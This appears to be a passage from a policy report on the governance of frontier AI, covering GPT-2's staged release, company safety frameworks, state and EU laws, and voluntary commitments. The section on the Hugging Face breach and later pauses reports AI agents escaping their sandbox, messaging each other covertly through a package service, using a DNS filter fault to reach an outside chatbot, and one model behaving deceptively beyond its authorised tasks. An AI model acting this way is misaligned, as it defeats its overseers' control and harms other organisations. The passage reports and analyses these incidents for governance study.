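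The directors' legal power was real, since nobody overturned the dismissal in court. But a company like OpenAI consists largely of people who can leave, and Microsoft was ready to employ them. Anthropic's trustees have the same problem, because they can choose directors but cannot make engineers stay.

The evidence that safety lost to profit in the crisis is weaker than it first appears. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board reported in March 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. The directors had also explained themselves so badly that employees had little reason to side with them. If the board had dismissed the chief executive over a specific dangerous model, and said so, it might have kept more of the staff.

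In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would free its business from the non-profit's control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could object, and after talks with them OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May 2025. The restructuring completed in October 2025 removed the cap on profits and left the non-profit with about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint the company's directors. Delaware's attorney general also obtained a commitment that a safety committee of the non-profit would have the power to halt a release. The two offices relied on charity law. They had no AI laboratory and lacked the technical knowledge to judge whether the committee would use its power well.

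### Google's principles and its advisory council

Google adopted its own rules in response to staff protests over Project Maven. In June 2018 Pichai published a set of AI Principles, in which the company promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

Google's management had written the principles and could change them, and in February 2025 the company removed the language on weapons and surveillance. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and Nolan reports that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over the deal. Google had set itself a limit, but the Pentagon was a customer with an interest in removing it, and more expertise would not have changed that interest.

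In March 2019 Google also set up an external advisory council, which was to have eight members and meet four times that year to discuss matters such as military work and the use of AI by authoritarian states. It had no power to decide anything. Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019) reported that it lasted barely more than a week. Thousands of employees had petitioned against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, over her comments about transgender people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change. The choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, revived the dispute about military work, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary. According to The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board*, a Google spokesperson said the council could not "function as we wanted" and that the company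 would find other ways of getting outside opinions.

The council lacked legitimacy because Google had picked the members itself, and its employees saw no reason to accept the choice. A public body can keep working even when people detest its members, because the law determines who appoints them.

In April 2019, shortly after cancelling the council, Google also disbanded a London panel that reviewed DeepMind's health care work, amid disagreements about the panel's effectiveness, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Slashdot's *Google Quietly Disbanded Another AI Review Board Following Disagreements*. Britain's data protection authority had already found in 2017 that a London hospital trust broke the law when it gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. Because a law on patient data already existed, the authority did not have to understand DeepMind's software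 very deeply to reach this finding. One person who had worked with DeepMind Health on its oversight argued, in the University of Cambridge's *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, that company ethics should push firms beyond the legal minimum, not help them avoid regulation. In 2019 there was hardly any legal minimum for general-purpose AI.

### GPT-2 in four stages

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any piece of writing for several paragraphs. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would not release the full model, because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam and abusive posts. It also withheld the training data and training code.

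OpenAI at first published only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. It called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. The idea of a staged release, in which each larger version follows after a period of study, came later, in May.

| 2019 | Version released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, to help people build detectors; partners could use the two larger ones |
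| August | 774 million | A report on the release so far and a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's writing |

(OpenAI's early announcements gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller versions.)

OpenAI made each of these decisions itself, and it could do so because it had the files. It did bring in outside researchers. Cornell University studied whether people believed the model's writing, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism studied how extremists could use the model. The University of Oregon worked on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detection. OpenAI chose these partners, negotiated an agreement with each of them, and decided how to act on their findings.

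### What the tests and the monitoring found

The Cornell researchers gave the model the opening of a real New York Times article and had it write the rest. In one early test, a person chose the better samples, and 72 percent of readers found the model's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for the real ones, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. A later test used an automatic process, which is closer to how a spammer would work. Readers rated the credibility of the 355-million-parameter version 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

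OpenAI said it was more inclined to release the full model because the last step was small. That reasoning is sound for a single release, since the 774-million version was already public and withholding the next one would have protected people from very little. But OpenAI itself had made the 774-million version public. A company that compares each model only with its own previous release can make a large change through many small steps without ever asking whether the total change is acceptable.

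The Middlebury researchers retrained GPT-2 on four kinds of extremist writing (white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist) and found that it could produce consistent propaganda for each. OpenAI's best detector caught the full model's text about 95 percent of the time, but the company thought a working system would need at least 99.9 percent. If a detector is right 95 percent of the time on both human and machine text, and one post in a hundred comes from a machine, then about five out of six posts it flags will be by people.

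Neither result stopped the release. OpenAI seems to have given more weight to the fact that it could not find anybody misusing the smaller versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company watched online forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly after the press coverage in February, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had died down by mid-May. OpenAI found no sign that any of them had built anything. Its November announcement, *GPT-2 1.5B release*, reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

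Forums are a good place to find amateurs, but a foreign intelligence service would not have discussed its plans there, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge. They divide possible attackers into the unskilled, people who can program a bit, and well-funded groups such as those working for states. They say that governments and specialist security firms are better equipped to deal with the last group than OpenAI, which could not devote significant resources to the problem. This counts against the idea that companies governed AI because only they understood it. OpenAI knew the model far better than any official did, but some officials knew more than OpenAI about the people most likely to do serious harm with it.

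OpenAI had also not said in advance what finding would lead it to withhold the full model. In August it said only that a partner's result or a case of misuse could change its plans. Without a stated threshold, outsiders could not check whether the evidence had been good enough. Companies later tried to set such thresholds in their safety frameworks.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it could be done. Nvidia trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI had expected some of this but had not known how quickly others would catch up, and it often found it unclear whom to contact at other laboratories about unreleased work. It could set an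 example but, unlike a regulator, could not require every laboratory to wait. By November, other developers had released larger models than the one OpenAI was still withholding.

Staged release did not necessarily work better later on. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how Stability AI initially offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through its own servers in 2022, and how the model leaked 12 days later.

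### The critics and OpenAI's answer

Academic researchers in language processing mostly disliked OpenAI's February decision to withhold GPT-2. The next day, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching organisation fast.ai, summarised their complaints in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). They thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it only to get into the news. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* added that other researchers could not fully verify the results.

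The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, made a more careful version of the charge. OpenAI had let a few journalists, but no academics, use the full model before the announcement, and headlines about a "robot apocalypse" followed. EFF pointed out that OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of dangers but no proper risk assessment. It also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure". In computer security, where the phrase comes from, a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it quiet until the manufacturer has fixed it. Believable fake news had no such fix, and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the full model. EFF doubted that any one laboratory could judge its own work objectively, and wanted a wider group of researchers and policy experts to have a say first.

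Hugh Zhang, an editor at the magazine The Gradient, thought secrecy was the wrong tool. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), he distinguished destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons, where restricting access is the only protection, from deceptive ones such as Photoshop, which lose most of their power once everybody knows what they can do. Stalin's doctored photographs fooled people because few knew that photographs could be altered. If GPT-2's release had to be delayed at all, Zhang wanted the delay to be short and have a fixed end. He also thought GPT-2's writing was too incoherent to be dangerous, but he had to correct part of that argument because he had linked to the wrong samples and the real ones were better. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply in the same magazine, argued that people had never relied so heavily on social media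 for the truth, and that fake media had never been so easy to make.

OpenAI responded mostly by changing what it did. It gave four research institutions the access that EFF had wanted for academics generally, published a long account of its reasoning, and released all four versions of the model within nine months. It maintained that the delay gave researchers time to study the risks and the public time to become more sceptical of what they read. The absence of visible misuse doesn't settle who was right, because the delay may have worked or the model may never have been very dangerous.

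The publicity charge is impossible to prove, and a company can want attention and be worried at the same time. The harm to openness is easier to see. When OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, it kept the model private and sold access through its own servers. This let it cut off abusive users and charge the others. With GPT-2, caution had lost OpenAI some goodwill and earned it nothing directly. From GPT-3 on, keeping the model private was also good business, so it became much harder to tell whether caution or profit was the main reason.

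### Whether OpenAI could have asked a public body

OpenAI asked public bodies for advice and talked to policymakers in defence and intelligence. Jack Clark, its policy director, spoke at the Global Engagement Center, a State Department office that countered foreign propaganda. In June 2019, OpenAI testified to Congress about synthetic media. It also knew that several governments had tried out GPT-2. In its February announcement, it urged governments to monitor the spread and effects of AI and to measure how fast its abilities were growing, so that laboratories and governments could make better decisions.

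No government body could have decided for OpenAI whether to release GPT-2. NIST tested face recognition systems but had no similar programme for language models, and it had no authority over releases. Britain's new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation could only advise. The US Commerce Department had asked in November 2018 whether it should restrict exports of some AI technologies, but American export rules generally exempt openly published software. A US agency that tried to forbid publication would also have faced a constitutional obstacle, because a federal appeals court had ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code.

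Biologists could get outside advice on whether to publish risky research. Years after their own meeting at Asilomar in 1975, the US government set up an advisory board on biosecurity. In 2011 the board read two unpublished papers on making bird flu spread between mammals and advised the journals to leave out details. It approved revised versions the next year. The board could not have stopped the journals from publishing, but it was independent of the scientists whose work it reviewed, and some of its members understood that work. Somebody could have set up a similar board for language models in 2019 with perhaps a dozen members, and the country had more than enough specialists to fill it.

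Two years after the GPT-2 release, an independent body to decide who should get early access to a model was still only a proposal. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of large general-purpose models, suggested giving that decision to a neutral "staged release board" or to federal auditors, so that outside testers would not have to fear that a company would shut them out for reporting something unflattering. OpenAI had kept the choice of partners for itself.

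## Company safety frameworks and the laws that made them compulsory

In 2023, frontier developers began to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for withholding a model, which OpenAI had not done for GPT-2. The non-profit evaluator METR introduced the idea, and Anthropic issued the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with such a document. No government required a framework when companies began publishing them, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have since passed laws that do. These laws leave most of the contents to the companies.

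### How a framework works

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 2026, covers four dangerous capabilities: helping people make known chemical or biological weapons, helping them develop new ones, sabotage by AI systems that organisations rely on heavily, and the automation of research.

A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the threshold for new weapons if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

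Staff then test the model. By early 2026, Anthropic's Claude models passed most of the company's quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. It could not show that the risk was high either, because a model that answers exam questions well may still be unable to guide a beginner through laboratory work. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous. According to Anthropic (2026), such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

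Anthropic adds safeguards when a model reaches, or may have reached, a threshold. Until February 2026, it grouped the required safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. In May 2025, it applied the third level, ASL-3, as a precaution, without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold. ASL-3 added classifiers, separate AI programs that detect and block dangerous user requests and model answers. It also added stronger security to prevent theft of the model's weights.

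Staff experts write a Risk Report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is good enough and what to do about development and release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway.

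The policy also requires the board to consult the Trust before approving changes to it. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to order an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's consent to the choice of reviewers. Employees can report breaches anonymously, and at least 200 of them must see the full Risk Report, but nobody outside the company can use the policy to stop a release.

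Anthropic says the framework pushed it to develop better safeguards. That is believable, because a safety team that can point to a published condition for launch has a stronger position against a product team than one that can only ask for more time.

### Thresholds that the company can rewrite

Anthropic has had particular trouble defining the threshold for automated research. It would now consider the threshold crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider it crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled and automated research was plausibly a large part of the reason. Progress compounds, so doubling its pace more than doubles a year's gains. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined effect is equivalent to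 a ninefold increase in computing power. At twice the pace, the effect over a year would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold. But Anthropic (2026) admitted that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out and that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later the company replaced the whole policy. It reworded the threshold in April and again in July, when it specified that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

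Anthropic wants the threshold to catch runaway acceleration, and the July change fits that aim. It also means that AI could do most of Anthropic's research without the company crossing the line. This matters for outsiders, because the policy makes external review compulsory only for models past this threshold, and then only if Anthropic has cut so much from the public report that readers cannot judge it. (The Trust can still ask for a review in other cases.)

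Some smaller, earlier changes also favoured the company. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days late. Some of the tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step, so they could have understated its abilities. The company extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the shorter one led to rushed work. In May 2025, when it first applied ASL-3, it decided that the security standard no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger from weapons came much more from large numbers of people using an unguarded model than from theft by a few employees. That may be right, but Anthropic could relax its rules without having to convince a regulator.

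### The promise to pause

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. The February 2026 rewrite dropped this as a general promise.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match their precautions before going ahead. In the more likely situation, where some rivals are close behind and careless, it says it would strongly consider pausing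 but does not commit to it. It also publishes a list of safety goals, which it says are not "hard commitments".

Anthropic gave three reasons for rewriting its safety framework. Its tests were too ambiguous to persuade other companies or governments to act. The federal government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth. Some safeguards were also more than one company could achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace.

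These reasons support the staffing explanation only in part. Companies cannot protect themselves from foreign intelligence services without the state, but the state has the experts for that technical work. A well-staffed agency might have been no better than Anthropic at interpreting the ambiguous tests, which supports Dean Ball's doubts about hiring. But an agency could have put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug regulators do, and kept a model off the market until the company had settled the question. The political climate has little to do with expertise, and a rule that bound every developer would have removed the fear of rivals. Anthropic agrees with much of this, writing that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate.

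The rewrite also strengthened parts of the policy. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months and disclose when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if other companies' models are just as risky. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were good.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds in each of three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches "High" in any area needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them.

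This second version, from April 2025, was weaker than the first in some ways. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company had removed mass persuasion from the risks it tracks. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI had also allowed itself to "adjust" its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. But the new version paid much more attention to the danger that a model might misbehave inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, welcomed that change but said the document "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not specify how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

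Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework, most recently in April 2026 (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2026). The latest version requires more protection against insiders and well-funded criminal or political groups. A year earlier, Anthropic had decided that its own standard would not cover sophisticated insiders. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, called the update an improvement but found its new governance section thin, with much left to internal judgement. In September 2025, Google had added harmful manipulation to its list of dangers, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own list.

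Companies with some of the best specialists in the world therefore disagreed about which dangers a framework should cover. Each could act on its own view because no public body had to choose between them. They are more alike on competition, and all three companies' safety rules now take their rivals' behaviour into account. Google warned in 2025 that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

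### The Hugging Face breach

In early July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, with some safeguards reduced to show the full extent of their ability. It had placed them in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how the models used an internal service that stored software packages. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged messages by writing files to the service, and the models then reached the internet through it. The service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

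OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* states that no one had told the models to attack Hugging Face. But OpenAI had seen models leaving their sandbox in late May and let the test run, according to Constantin's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites the company's technical account.

Two employees had also warned top executives months earlier, writing that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models would come out on time, according to a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees said the company added no security measures in response. An OpenAI spokesman said the company takes every such concern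 seriously and has slowed some of its development, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation. Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed similar escapes.

The Preparedness Framework did not prevent any of this. OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought the models might already have passed it. That decision was OpenAI's to make, and in *Path to Astra* on 1 September it named a different model, Astra, as its first at the Critical level.

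The company also left some tests of models with access to tools unmonitored, because its monitoring had concentrated on models that employees used in their work and on the largest training runs. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

The people reading the reports at the American car-safety agency did not understand air bags, and the agency missed the faulty General Motors ignition switch. At OpenAI, by contrast, two employees understood the problem and raised the alarm, but executives with a release date to meet overruled them. An outside inspector with the right to see those emails and delay the test might have prevented the breach without knowing more about AI than the two employees did.

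### Two pauses and a cancelled release

OpenAI's behaviour after the breach is some of the best evidence for self-governance. On 18 August 2026, the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The company had also expanded its monitoring, which used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it monitored. If the monitoring system flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had to stop the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

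Anthropic did not pause. It argued that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

An incident on 20 September soon tested the new arrangements. An OpenAI agent in training found a fault in the filter on DNS, the system that turns internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. Stopping the work took two and a half hours, far longer than the company's standard from a month earlier. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the mechanism for stopping it had failed. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central control that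 can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds, whatever program the researcher is running.

According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI also dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra during that pause because the model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

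No American agency ordered any of this, and the accord that the White House arranged with the companies that September was voluntary. OpenAI lost time and money in a close race, so companies do sometimes restrain themselves. The timing weakens the case, though, because the company slowed down after its models had broken into another firm and while journalists were investigating it. In May it had pressed ahead despite the same kind of evidence. Outsiders also do not know what score GPT-6.1 Astra would have needed to pass.

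In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. "Many" is vague, and the people who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Still, these employees have the most access to the models and the most relevant knowledge.

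Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and OpenAI's description of its work supports that. According to 日本時事新聞, the models OpenAI's employees use in their daily work can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. Researchers had also set 10,000 agents to work together on a single mathematics problem, more than customers normally use. If the strongest models are kept internal, a safety framework or law that applies only at release will not cover them.

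### What four laws require

Legislators had few experts of their own to write technical standards, so most of them passed laws requiring the kind of safety framework that companies had invented. This approach is called management-based regulation.

| Law | What the company writes | What officials receive | Who on the public side can judge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | A public framework, and a public report with each new model | Incident reports within 15 days; regular summaries of risks from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services; the attorney general's lawyers |
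| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A public framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | A public framework | Incident reports | Mostly private auditors, from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act (duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026) | A framework, and a report on each model | Both documents, and reports of serious incidents | The Commission's AI Office, with a panel of outside scientists |

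### California

California's SB 53 is the clearest case of a government leaving work to AI developers because they knew more. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice, and the legislature followed much of what they proposed when it wrote SB 53. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the law into practice, that the state trusts companies to design their own precautions because they have much of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies the means to check what the companies claim. The companies' disclosures are also supposed to supply evidence for better laws later.

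The full duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer must publish and follow a framework that covers its thresholds, its safeguards, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally. The law does not set the thresholds. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to the full duties.

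California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, mostly deals with earthquakes, floods and wildfires. It has begun to acquire some AI expertise by hiring Michael Chen, who co-wrote *Trust but Verify*, from the University of Oxford. The paper's list of contributors also shows that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic and that Dean Ball, who advised on the paper, went to OpenAI. Three people are too few to support conclusions about the labour market, but the state is plainly recruiting from the same small group as the companies it oversees.

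The Hugging Face breach exposes a weakness in California's reporting rule, because lawyers could argue about whether it counted as a critical safety incident. Most of the types of event that qualify involve death, injury or a catastrophe. Another type is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. Singer and colleagues write that California will need to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

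The law has also led companies to keep their compulsory frameworks separate from their voluntary policies. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the requirements of California and the EU, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. California can penalise a developer that breaks the framework it publishes under SB 53, so a cautious company lawyer will want that framework to promise as little as possible. The state would find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy, although the law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

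### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state would have had to decide which risks were unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) puts the fine for a first violation at up to $1 million. The new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which normally supervises banks and insurers. Its examiners are used to checking whether a firm describes its own risks honestly, but they will need new colleagues who can judge whether a test for biological weapons is sound.

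Illinois dealt with its lack of specialists differently, by turning to auditors. A law signed in July 2026 made it the first state to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors can spend weeks inside a company, which gives them access that a state official reading a published document does not have.

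It is less clear who will do the audits. Anthropic concedes in its policy that "there are no well-established organizations or procedures" for outside review of its Risk Reports. It is also much easier for an auditor to confirm that a company ran the tests it promised than to establish that they were the right tests. If developers choose and pay their auditors, Illinois will have the problem that Clark and Hadfield described with credit rating agencies, and officials who cannot judge a model themselves may not notice when an audit is too lenient.

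### The European Union

The EU has more power over frontier developers than any American state. Its AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep their models secure. The Act does not say in detail how, so the Commission had independent experts draw up a code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies that sign agree to write a safety framework and to send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, before the model goes on the market. Signing is voluntary, but companies that refuse, as Meta did, must still meet the Act's requirements some other way.

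The companies' own documents shaped the code, which then influenced later documents. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template, based mainly on the code, with blanks for a developer to fill in. The template makes it easier for a new company to comply, and also to produce a respectable document without much thought.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software, but it left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

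The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and require a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It had more than 125 employees in 2025, though many worked in areas such as research and industrial policy. A panel of up to 60 independent scientists can alert it to dangers. European officials therefore have the legal authority and at least part of the technical capacity to question a company's judgement, which makes the EU the best place to see how developers respond when a regulator disagrees with them. By December 2026, however, the office had held its enforcement powers for only four months.

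Those powers may not reach the models that most worry the companies' own staff. Constantin reported that the European rules may not cover the model OpenAI blamed for the Hugging Face breach. The Act's duties mainly concern models that a company puts on the European market, and OpenAI had never planned to release this one. The Commission could keep such a model out of Europe, but its developer could still use it in California.

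## Promises arranged by governments, 2023 to 2026

Before most of those laws took effect, governments asked AI companies for promises. Officials invited executives to the White House or to an international summit and announced what the companies had agreed to do. These voluntary commitments were public and carried no legal penalty of their own. The American government arranged one set in 2023 under President Biden, who wanted laws to follow, and another in September 2026 under President Trump, who opposes federal legislation on AI.

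### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments. The most important was red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system do harm. The companies would use both their own testers and outside specialists. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the tests would give significant attention to weapons, hacking, social harms such as bias, and a model's ability to copy itself.

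The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal employees, reward outsiders who reported flaws, help people recognise AI-generated images and sound, and publish a report on each major new model. Some promises were much firmer than others. The promise on weights meant limiting access to staff who needed it for their jobs. The last of the eight was to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, which the companies already had good reason to do.

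The July commitments that concerned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any already on the market, including GPT-4. A company could release a weaker model without testing it and not break its commitments. In September 2023 eight more companies signed: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Few of them were likely to build anything more powerful than GPT-4, so the July wording would have required very little of them. The version they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, instead covers any model more powerful than the company's own best.

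Both groups said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues, which made the promises a stopgap. The Biden administration called them a first step and wrote that managing the risks would take "new laws, rules, oversight, and enforcement". In October 2023 it issued an order that used an existing law on defence production to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress passed nothing to replace the promises. The commitments don't specify whose regulations would end them, so a company could argue that regulations in California or the European Union have already released it from some of them.

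One of the eight commitments was to set up or join a forum for shared safety standards. Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit body that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and flaws in their models. It somewhat resembles the self-regulatory organisations of American finance, but those can fine or expel a firm and work under a government agency, whereas the Forum answers to the companies that fund it.

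### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu AI of China, Mistral of France and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, and four more joined later. Each agreed to publish a safety framework in time for the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had one, so the governments were asking the rest of the industry to follow. Officials set no thresholds and left each company to decide which risks were intolerable, with advice from its home government "as appropriate".

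One promise in the Seoul text went further than anything in the White House text. Companies agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. But a company can move its threshold instead of stopping. In February 2026 Anthropic, a signatory, dropped its own general promise to pause, and the Seoul text has no procedure for such a case.

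### How well the companies kept their word

The most direct test of the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies: the original 15 and Apple, which signed in 2024. They gave credit only for what a company had disclosed publicly.

OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero there, so the other five averaged about 54 percent.

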